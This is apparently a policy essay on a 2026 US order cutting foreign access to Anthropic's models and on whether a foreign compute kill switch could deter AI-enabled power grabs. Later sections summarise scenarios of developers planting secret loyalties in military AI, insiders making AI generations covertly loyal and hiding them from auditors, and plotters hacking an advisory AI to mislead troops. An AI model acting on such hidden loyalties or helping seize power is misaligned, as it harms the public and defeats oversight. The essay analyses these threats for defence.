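Many European politicians saw the order as a kill switch used against them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls it "the materialisation of the 'kill switch'" and says it deliberately targeted users outside the United States. The order's wording supports this reading. It sorted people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed, so a French engineer protecting a hospital lost access, while the order did not apply to an American criminal.

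*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) makes the same criticism but rejects the conclusion that Washington was aiming at Europe. Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law and regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone. Officials had no quick legal way to force the company to withdraw a product from Americans. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a drug. Export controls were available immediately, and they apply to foreigners.

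This explains the first two weeks well, since Americans lost the models too. Chavez likewise describes the order as a general withdrawal from foreign markets rather than a cut-off aimed at one country. The same explanation fits the partial return less well. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos before the order. When the government began restoring access to Mythos 5, it chose American organisations, though it let their foreign employees use the model too. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. The allies were probably not the target, but they had to wait longer than American organisations for access.

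Lutnick's public explanation would not have reassured them. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Washington's motive affects what allies should fear next. If it meant to put pressure on Europe, the next trade dispute could bring another cut-off. If it was reacting to a security report, the next cut-off could come from a flaw that no European government can predict or prevent. Christakis accepts that in either case one government's decision cut the whole world off from the models, reportedly after a ninety-minute ultimatum. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have come to rely on it. The allies were alarmed mostly by the thought of losing something they did rely on.

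The next cut-off might also do Washington less harm. The June order was damaging partly because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners. A company that could check nationality could keep its American customers and disconnect everyone else.

### What governments said

The European Commission complained that the order treated Europe like everyone else. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called Europe a trusted partner and said it "must be able to act on its own terms", according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7*. When the order came, the Commission had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was milder at the G7 summit in Evian, which opened three days after the order. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that she said it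 was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and that she praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly.

French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned access on and off like a light. The French council called for public buyers to prefer European suppliers and for governments to reserve part of their publicly funded computing for research on leading models. It also warned that Washington could still shut off American services that run in data centres in France.

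*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports reactions from Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the central question for national security was "a question of our AI capability", and the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the summit that the G7 should produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first. Cohere would benefit if governments looked for alternatives to American models.

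In a joint statement, the G7 promised closer coordination on advanced AI. It asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

### What they did

The Commission published its main plan for reducing dependence, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. It covers chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Chavez recounts that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, presenting the package, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Fear of a cut-off therefore helped to shape the package, but it came too early to be a response to the cut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

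Its best-known part is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest requires data centres in the EU, and the highest requires control over the whole supply chain, free from foreign interference. Public bodies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, but Nolan says only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard. Chavez adds that even a European-owned service may depend on American chips, software or models.

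| European step | Timing | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament replaces Google with the French search engine Qwant | Before the order | Change of supplier |
| Germany, France and the Netherlands move public-sector systems off Microsoft | Before the order | Change of supplier |
| Commission publishes the sovereignty package | 3 June, before the order | Proposed laws and investment target |
| Macron promises more funding for French AI | 17 June, after the order | Promise |
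| Parliament's draft report extends CADA's rules to some private companies | After the order | Draft amendment |

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament's researchers updated their briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The draft report would make sovereignty requirements compulsory for private operators of critical services, and European telecoms companies urged caution about this, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. In November, members of the Parliament argued that the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

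The June order may have strengthened the case for digital sovereignty, but the European Parliament had already called for more of it before the Commission proposed its cloud and AI act. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up European alternatives.

The package aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, which is modest for the task. In June the Commission had not confirmed how to finance it. The full sum would buy 14 data centres at the price of Amazon's New Carlisle site, with nothing left for chip factories or software.

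CADA also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or 17 to 25 per cent growth a year. The world's AI computing power has been growing by about 160 per cent a year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because newer chips do more computing in the same building, but the gap is so wide that Europe's share of AI compute could shrink even if the plan succeeds.

The order may still have a lasting effect. Passing laws and building data centres takes longer than the five months between the order and late November, and Galileo began services 14 years after the EU approved its development.

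### Access as well as independence

Within four days of the order, G7 leaders were discussing how to get the models back by exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick around the summit's opening dinner. The EU also wanted Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet made available to any European bank, to study the model's effects. Macron led talks on the exemption with other leaders and AI executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The EU pressed for closer cooperation rather than make a fuss, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

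In its strongest form, the single-use claim is that the other side stops cooperating once the holder uses the switch. The allies did lose trust after the cut-off, but they responded by asking for better terms, and some wanted more American AI than before. Chavez takes this as a sign that they want to depend on American AI under rules, so he thinks Washington could win them over by limiting its own power to cut them off.

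That may be too hopeful. A government that plans to leave still needs the best available models while it builds its own, so it has reason to ask for access whether it plans to stay or leave. Macron pleaded for access while promising money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The order also cut off only two new models for 18 days, which gives little evidence of how Europe would react to losing all American AI for six months.

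The five senators warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the order. The share price reflects investors' expectations, so it is weaker evidence of such a shift than contracts or usage figures would be.

American companies reacted differently. On the day of the partial return, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to. Anthropic had just lost its best models for two weeks, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. Using the power once probably made the next threat more believable to companies that cannot easily leave American jurisdiction. Whether a switch still works as a threat after its first use therefore depends heavily on whether the people it affects can go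 elsewhere.

### The International Criminal Court's email

A smaller case began when the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez recounts that the company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service entirely.

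If those reports are right, the court gave up one account to keep all the others. This was closer to a deterrent threat than the Fable order was, because the court knew what it had to do to avoid the larger loss, and Microsoft never had to carry out the threat. The threat came through a company trying to obey American law, so it would have been credible even if Microsoft wanted to keep the customer.

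Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council. The council also notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Despite these cases, the EU relied on foreign suppliers for 70 per cent of its cloud computing in June 2026. Most European customers could assume they would never be on a sanctions list. They will find the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 harder to dismiss because it applied to every foreigner.

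## Which kinds of power grab could the threat deter?

A threat to stop a country's AI compute can deter only people whose plans depend on that compute. Four questions help to sort the power grabs that it could deter from those that it could not:

1. Can outsiders see the grab in time to stop it?
2. Does the grab need the controlled compute while it is under way?
3. Would the winner remove the switch anyway?
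4. Would losing the compute defeat the grab?

The switch's holder cannot respond to a power grab it hasn't noticed, and it has little reason to save the switch if the winner would remove it. Whether using the switch would work depends on how the usurper relies on compute. For example, a usurper may need a great deal of compute to design weapons, but shutting down that compute would not take away existing weapons.

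Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI-run forces, so the answers come from scenarios. Ordinary coups and foreign governments' attempts to prevent them offer evidence by analogy.

### Coups with AI-run forces

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, planning and hacking. It describes four ways to seize power with military AI:

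- A head of state gets the army to buy robots that put the leader's orders above the law.
- A developer hides a loyalty to itself in the systems it supplies to the army.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else disables part of an automated army and takes over the rest.
- A leader or company secretly builds a new force in automated factories.

Such a coup would be obvious once it began, but it might be over within hours. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The holder would need a switch that works that fast, and governments ready to use it the same day. The holder would have no reason to save the switch for later, because the winner of the coup would remove it.

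Whether a shutdown would defeat the coup depends on where the AI runs. Robots that take instructions from a data centre would lose them, while drones that run AI on their own chips could keep flying. Armies have good reason to prefer such drones, since an enemy can jam a link to a data centre. The switch might therefore stop the planning, hacking and factories but leave the weapons working.

### What officers expect of one another

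A shutdown could still defeat a coup without disarming anyone if it changed officers' minds about who would win. Singh, in *Seizing power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side the others will join.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice of side. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the coup plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but they cancelled their attack on the parliament because they had become almost certain that their troops would not obey.

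A coup "has to appear to be inevitable", Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. A credible threat to stop the compute could make a coup look less inevitable. Suppose an officer gains 10 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 30 by joining one that fails. The loss is larger because choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. The officer joins only if the coup seems more than 75 per cent likely to succeed.

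If AI-run forces raise that estimate to 80 per cent, the officer joins. But if there is also a 25 per cent chance that a foreign shutdown will defeat the coup, the estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent, and the officer stays out. In this example, any chance above about 6 per cent would keep the officer out. Other officers can make the same calculation, and each one who stays out lowers the coup's odds further. The threat has to be public to work this way, because officers need to know that their colleagues have heard it too.

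In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Stopping the system's compute would stop these false messages, and personnel would have to ask each other what was going on.

Influencing people's expectations doesn't help if robots have already replaced those people. The threat's effect on officers is therefore most useful while an army still relies on both people and machines. Once the army relies on machines alone, a shutdown may do more direct damage.

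Orbach also doubts that Singh's conclusions hold everywhere. Singh's sample starts in 1950, and seven of the eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, a coup by junior officers collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down, because soldiers regarded his authority as divine. A foreign government has no such authority. It could change what officers expect, but a usurper could present the shutdown as a foreign attack and ask them to defend the country.

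The holder would also have to leave communications working. Turkish coup plotters seized a major television station in 2016, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. A shutdown that disabled messaging apps could help plotters by cutting off their opponents' communications.

### Open self-coups

When a president suspends the legislature or cancels an election, foreign governments know within hours. A leader who plans to rule through AI would also remove the kill switch after winning. But it is unclear whether the leader needs AI at all.

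Many self-coups have relied on willing soldiers. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* explains that relatively weak, apolitical armies tend to go along with self-coups because a president can win over a neglected army more easily than a powerful one. Before his self-coup, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, appointed a military doctor as health minister and promoted top officers. Shutting down Tunisia's AI chips would not have stopped him, because he relied on soldiers.

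The threat would matter more to a leader whose soldiers and officials would refuse to help. Forethought imagines a popular president who replaces government staff with AI systems that prioritize the president's directives and only minimally check whether orders are legal. If that president lacked loyal people to take over the work, losing the compute could end the self-coup.

A holder who acts after the self-coup has begun is no longer deterring it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling calls threats meant to make someone act "compellence", whereas deterrence is meant to stop them from starting. Compellence needs a deadline, a clear demand and a believable promise to end the pressure if the other side complies.

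Schelling describes a threat from 1945 that resembles the threat to use a kill switch. French forces had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Whoever holds the kill switch could respond to an open self-coup with a similarly clear demand, such as reopening the legislature by Friday. But a usurper who gives in might go to prison, and so has more reason to resist than de Gaulle, who only had to give up a valley.

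### Insiders at an AI company

The chief executive of an AI company could start a takeover without anyone outside noticing. In Forethought's account, the chief executive first replaces employees with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and eventually the army buys systems that have it. Auditors may miss the secret loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the company's, and the company may hide how capable its internal models are.

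A threat does little to deter someone who expects to stay hidden. If foreign governments have only a 30 per cent chance of noticing in time, the threat falls far short of what the earlier game required, even when a failed usurper also faced prison.

If someone did notice, a shutdown could work very well, because the plan needs a large AI workforce running for months. Stopping the company's chips would halt it, provided the loyal systems had not yet spread to the army. The host's government would usually want to stop the takeover too, and it could order the company to shut down. A foreign switch would be a backup in case the insiders had deceived or corrupted the officials who should give that order. A government that survived with foreign help might well keep the switch, so the claim that it can be used only once is weaker here.

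### A state that wants to dominate others

A lawful government might use AI to dominate other countries. This is not a power grab in the usual sense, since nobody seizes the state unlawfully. But Forethought warns that people who took over the country with the most advanced AI might go on to control much of the rest of the world.

The holder would then be one of the intended victims, so it would have much to gain from using the switch and no reason to save it. The leading state would also need its compute throughout the attempt, unless it had already built weapons that gave it a decisive advantage. Outsiders can see large data centres but cannot easily tell whether the AI inside is designing medicines or planning a cyberattack on their missiles.

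80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for a verified deal between the United States and China. If the deal broke down, each country could use kill switches to destroy compute that the other had added since signing. The switches would be designed to work only once, but that limit matters little when the losing side might never get another chance to use them anyway.

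Kokotajlo's switches would not affect older chips, so they would be weak at first and grow stronger. If a country's compute doubled every nine months, chips added after the deal would provide 60 per cent of its compute after one year and 84 per cent after two. A deal that slowed AI development would probably slow the growth in compute too. The threat would be more credible than one from a middle-sized ally because each superpower could punish the other for cheating. But each would also have the best chance of secretly disarming the switches on its soil.

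### Why gradual erosion is the hardest case

A leader can also take power slowly by replacing judges, changing election rules and prosecuting opponents. Forethought expects AI to make this easier. AI could make surveillance cheap, let a government enforce laws selectively against its critics, and replace staff in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI might win landslide elections with better propaganda. Much of this could be legal, and it might not require much compute in any one week.

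The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi said that he had defeated his rivals by "cutting them off like slices of salami" (Maass 2021, *Salami Tactics*). Schelling compares the method to the behavior of a child told not to go in the water. The child dips in his feet, then stands up, then wades. Each step is so much like the last that the parent sees no clear point at which to object, and is soon calling to him not to swim out of sight.

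Maass analyses states that expand their territory in this way. He finds that the method appeals to them more when retaliation would be damaging and reversal is unlikely, when each move is easy to complete before anyone responds, and when the aggressor can calm fears about what comes next. A leader eroding democracy often has all of these advantages. Shutting down a country's compute over the appointment of one judge would do great damage, the appointment takes only a signature, and the leader can always give an innocent reason for it.

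Suppose a takeover has ten steps, each of which does 10 units of damage. A shutdown at the start would have an 80 per cent chance of reversing the damage. Each step lowers that chance by 8 percentage points, because it removes some of the judges, officials and journalists who could make use of the shutdown.

| Steps taken | Damage so far | Chance that a shutdown reverses it | Expected benefit of a shutdown |
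|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 56% | 16.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 7 | 70 | 24% | 16.8 |
| 9 | 90 | 8% | 7.2 |

If a shutdown does 8 units of harm and gives up a reserve value of 12, the holder loses 20 by acting. The expected benefit never exceeds 20, so the holder never gains from a shutdown. Early on the damage is too small, and later the chance of success is too low. A holder with a reusable switch would lose only the 8 and would act after the second step, when the expected benefit is 12.8. The single-use claim therefore applies most strongly to gradual erosion.

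In this example, a holder that looked ahead could do better by acting after the first step if it saw more than about a 20 per cent chance that the other nine would follow. But many governments make one questionable appointment and stop there. Waiting for the next step would give the holder better evidence, and because this is true after every step, the holder always has a reasonable argument for delay.

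By the time the holders are sure that a leader is seizing power, they have to make the leader undo changes rather than just stop. Schelling observes that the demand "Go back" leads to the question "How far?" The holders could demand that the leader dismiss the new judges, repeat the last election or repeal five years of laws. They may disagree about which to demand, and they will have accepted most of those changes when they happened.

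### Would tripwires help?

A published list of acts that would lead to a shutdown is a set of tripwires, and a careful usurper would stay just short of them. In a dissertation on small forces stationed in threatened countries, Slack argues that these forces can deter open war if the government that sent them can send reinforcements, but that they don't prevent hostile acts below the level of war. A tripwire against cancelling elections would likewise leave a leader free to hold unfair ones.

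A treaty could instead trigger a shutdown when the total number of abuses reaches a set limit. Suppose it lists ten lesser abuses, and a lawful government has a 5 per cent chance of committing each during a term of office, independently of the rest. If any single abuse led to a shutdown, about 40 per cent of lawful governments would suffer one. If it took three abuses, only about 1 per cent would. A usurper who needed seven of the ten would still trigger a shutdown at the third, while it had a reasonable chance of working.

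Abuses tend to come together, so an innocent but clumsy government would reach three more often than this suggests. Governments would also argue over what counts. Still, a running total removes the main advantage of salami tactics, because each new step is added to the earlier ones.

Schelling suggests that a state that cannot build reliable tripwires may instead deter small violations by sometimes reacting to one unexpectedly. If a power grab takes ten steps and each brings a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown, the chance of at least one shutdown is 65 per cent. But a lawful government that took a single such step for good reasons would also run a 10 per cent risk, and few governments would install a switch on those terms. Unpredictable responses would be easier to accept if they only slowed some of the chips.

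### Outside pressure on coup plotters

Some regional organisations already make a standing threat against power grabs, called a democracy clause. This treaty rule lets members punish, and usually suspend, a state whose democratic government has been overthrown. By the early 2010s, eight organisations had one.

Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, found that between 1991 and 2008, states covered by one of these clauses were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and attempts against them were less likely to succeed, though the evidence varied widely from case to case. Genna and Hiroi (2015), in *Do democracy clauses matter?*, compared 40 regional organisations and found that the clauses reduced coups and democratic backsliding.

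Africa has the most experience of coups. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) reports at least 214 attempts there since 1960, about half of them successful, and an especially sharp decline in coups after 2000. *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) credits the African Union (AU) with deterring coups and finds that it had a larger effect than the end of the Cold War.

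Other explanations are hard to rule out. Governments that sign democracy clauses may already be more stable or more committed to democracy. The clauses also spread just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow ended their practice of recognising almost anyone who controlled a capital. Marinov and Goemans (2014), in *Coups and Democracy*, attribute much of the decline in coups to Western pressure. They find that most of the successful coups before 1991 led to lasting rule by the winners, while most later ones led to competitive elections. The countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold such elections after a coup.

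Powell and colleagues also find that the AU deterred coups even where it seemed to lack leverage. If they are right, the AU's disapproval may have mattered more than its penalties. A kill switch would add a much larger penalty, but it would not give its holders any more legitimacy.

The threat later lost credibility. Wobig found that regional organisations had punished or condemned every successful coup in covered states since 2000. *Coup d'état continues to surge* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025) counts eleven coups in nine African states since 2020 and attributes them partly to lax enforcement. The AU did not suspend Chad after soldiers installed the late president's son in 2021. It suspended Gabon after a coup in 2023. The coup leader then won an election with about 90 per cent of the vote, and the AU readmitted Gabon even though AU rules bar coup leaders from standing.

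This sequence fits the idea that plotters notice when others escape punishment. But a wave of coups also makes enforcement harder, since an organisation cannot easily isolate half a region. Severe punishment doesn't always deter the next plotters either. According to DIIS's *The “politics of coups” shape the response to West Africa´s military juntas*, West African governments may have sanctioned Mali heavily to discourage other coups. But Guinea and Burkina Faso had coups as well.

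Plotters can adapt to the threat of punishment by making a coup look legal, as they did in Honduras in 2009. After soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country, the legislature accepted a resignation letter he had supposedly written, and his replacement called the transition entirely legal. No country recognised the new government, and Wobig cites an estimate that sanctions may have cost as much as $2 billion, but the government held on until elections that November. A usurper facing a kill switch would have an even stronger reason to invent a legal disguise, because a few days of doubt among the switch's holders might be enough for the coup to succeed.

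Pressure can also have unwanted effects. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* finds that coup leaders whom foreign governments condemn tend to become more authoritarian, whereas those with support from democracies have a reason to hold elections, though this may be partly because foreign governments condemn the worst leaders most. In *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, Langer finds, from 1972 to 2013 data, that Western sanctions at first raise the likelihood of a coup in the target country by more than 4 percentage points. Since the Cold War, the increase has been 1.7 points. Sanctions may therefore help remove a usurper, but another general could take over.

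Trade sanctions usually take months or years to do serious harm, while a kill switch could act within a day. The record of sanctions may therefore understate what a shutdown could do to a coup in its first week. It is a better guide to what a shutdown could do to a usurper who survives that week. Grauvogel and von Soest (2014) report in *Claims to legitimacy count* that undemocratic governments have proved extremely persistent despite long periods of sanctions.

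### Weaker responses to quieter grabs

Foreign governments react most strongly to sudden, visible events. von Soest and Wahman (2013), in *Are All Dictators Equal?*, studied American and European sanctions meant to improve democracy or human rights in authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010. In a Good Authority article on the same research, they report that the overthrow of an elected leader raised the probability of sanctions in a given year by 50 percentage points, and that rigged elections raised it by less.

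They also find that governments avoid punishing countries when doing so would hurt their own interests. Sanctions were more likely against poor countries in crisis, and less likely against countries with more Western investment or a more pro-Western foreign policy. Zimbabwe was sanctioned, for example, while Egypt under Hosni Mubarak largely was not. This is discouraging for a plan in which allies would shut down compute in the United States, since they would have more to lose from confronting it than almost any other country.

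The AU's record shows a similar gap. In *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025), Hosoi finds that since 2007, coups that were not purely military have rarely led to sanctions. Dersso and Shewadeg want the AU to be firmer with elected leaders who manipulate term limits or rig elections. They cite Guinea-Bissau, where they say the incumbent organised a coup in November 2025 to avoid losing an election.

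The main evidence on the other side is Genna and Hiroi's finding that democracy clauses reduce backsliding. Belonging to an organisation with such a clause may discourage backsliding even when nobody imposes a penalty, because a leader who weakens democracy too much risks losing trade and influence. A holder could perhaps make access to new chips conditional in the same way, which would do less harm than a shutdown.

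The weaker response to self-coups matters because self-coups may also be harder to reverse. Zhu's *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses data on self-coups from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders who take power in a coup lose it sooner than those who extend their rule through a self-coup.

### Hospitals and other civilian users

A full shutdown would harm people who have nothing to do with the power grab. Doctors could lose systems they use to diagnose patients, and banks and delivery companies could stop working. If AI had replaced much of the workforce, as Forethought thinks possible, food might not reach the shops.

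Suppose stopping a grab is worth 100 units, a shutdown has an even chance of succeeding, and the holder has no reason to save the switch for later. The holder can accept up to 50 units of harm. If each day of the shutdown does 4 units of harm, it can last 12 days. If the country comes to depend more on AI and each day does 10 units, it can last only five. With greater dependence, a shutdown would also weaken a usurper more quickly, but it might harm sick people first.

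Schelling notes that a blockade hurts nobody at first, which makes it easier to start. Cutting off future chip deliveries has the same advantage, but shutting down running chips doesn't, unless the switch holder can keep essential services going.

A usurper could make that very difficult. Schelling mentions an argument that the Soviet Union might prefer to keep its missiles close to its cities, so that an enemy could not attack one without the other. Similarly, a usurper could run police surveillance and hospital records on the same chips. Chips set aside in advance for essential services would help, but only if the usurper could not move other work onto them.

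The holders' fear of harming civilians also weakens the threat. A usurper who thinks they would never switch off hospitals has little reason to heed their warnings. And if the holders did switch off hospitals, people who had been ready to resist the usurper might blame the foreigners instead.

### Grabs beyond the switch's reach

Some power grabs would need too little compute for a switch over large data centres to matter. A leader with a few rented chips could still get advice on propaganda or legal loopholes. The compute needed for a given task also keeps falling. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites a model that may have cost about $43,000 to train and says an equivalent now costs about $73. A switch that covered only the largest sites would miss more and more power grabs as smaller sites became sufficient to support them.

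A usurper could also use compute in another country. ControlAI notes that American companies could move their work to data centres in places such as the United Arab Emirates or China. The kill switch's holders would then need the cooperation of those governments, which might prefer the usurper to win.

A shutdown would come too late to stop other power grabs, either because they would be over quickly or because the plotters would have done all their computing beforehand. If plotters have already used AI to design drones, find security flaws and compile lists of opponents, a shutdown would keep them from producing more of these but not from using the ones they have.

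Getting around the switch would still take preparation, which could discourage less determined people. Forethought argues that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might prevent most attempts.

The verdicts below assume that the switch covers most of the host's large data centres and that the holder can stop them within a day.

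| Kind of grab | Seen in time? | Needs the compute? | Would the winner remove the switch? | Would losing compute defeat it? | Could the threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden coup with AI-run forces | Yes, but perhaps only hours before it succeeds | Yes, if data centres direct the forces | Yes | Often, unless the weapons carry their own chips | Possibly, if the holders can act fast enough; doubt among officers would help |
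| Open self-coup | Yes | Only if AI replaces unwilling soldiers and officials | Very likely, if the leader rules through AI | Yes, if too few people would do the work instead | Yes, for a leader who depends on AI; this is the best case |
| Gradual erosion | Each step is visible, but the plan is not | Usually not much | Perhaps, but only late | Rarely | Hardly; each step is too small to justify a shutdown |
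| Takeover by company insiders | Probably not | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Yes, until loyal systems reach the army | Weakly, because insiders expect to stay hidden; the switch is more useful as a backup |
| Leading state dominating others | Partly | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Yes, until it has decisive weapons | Possibly, if the holder can withstand retaliation and the host has not disarmed the switch |
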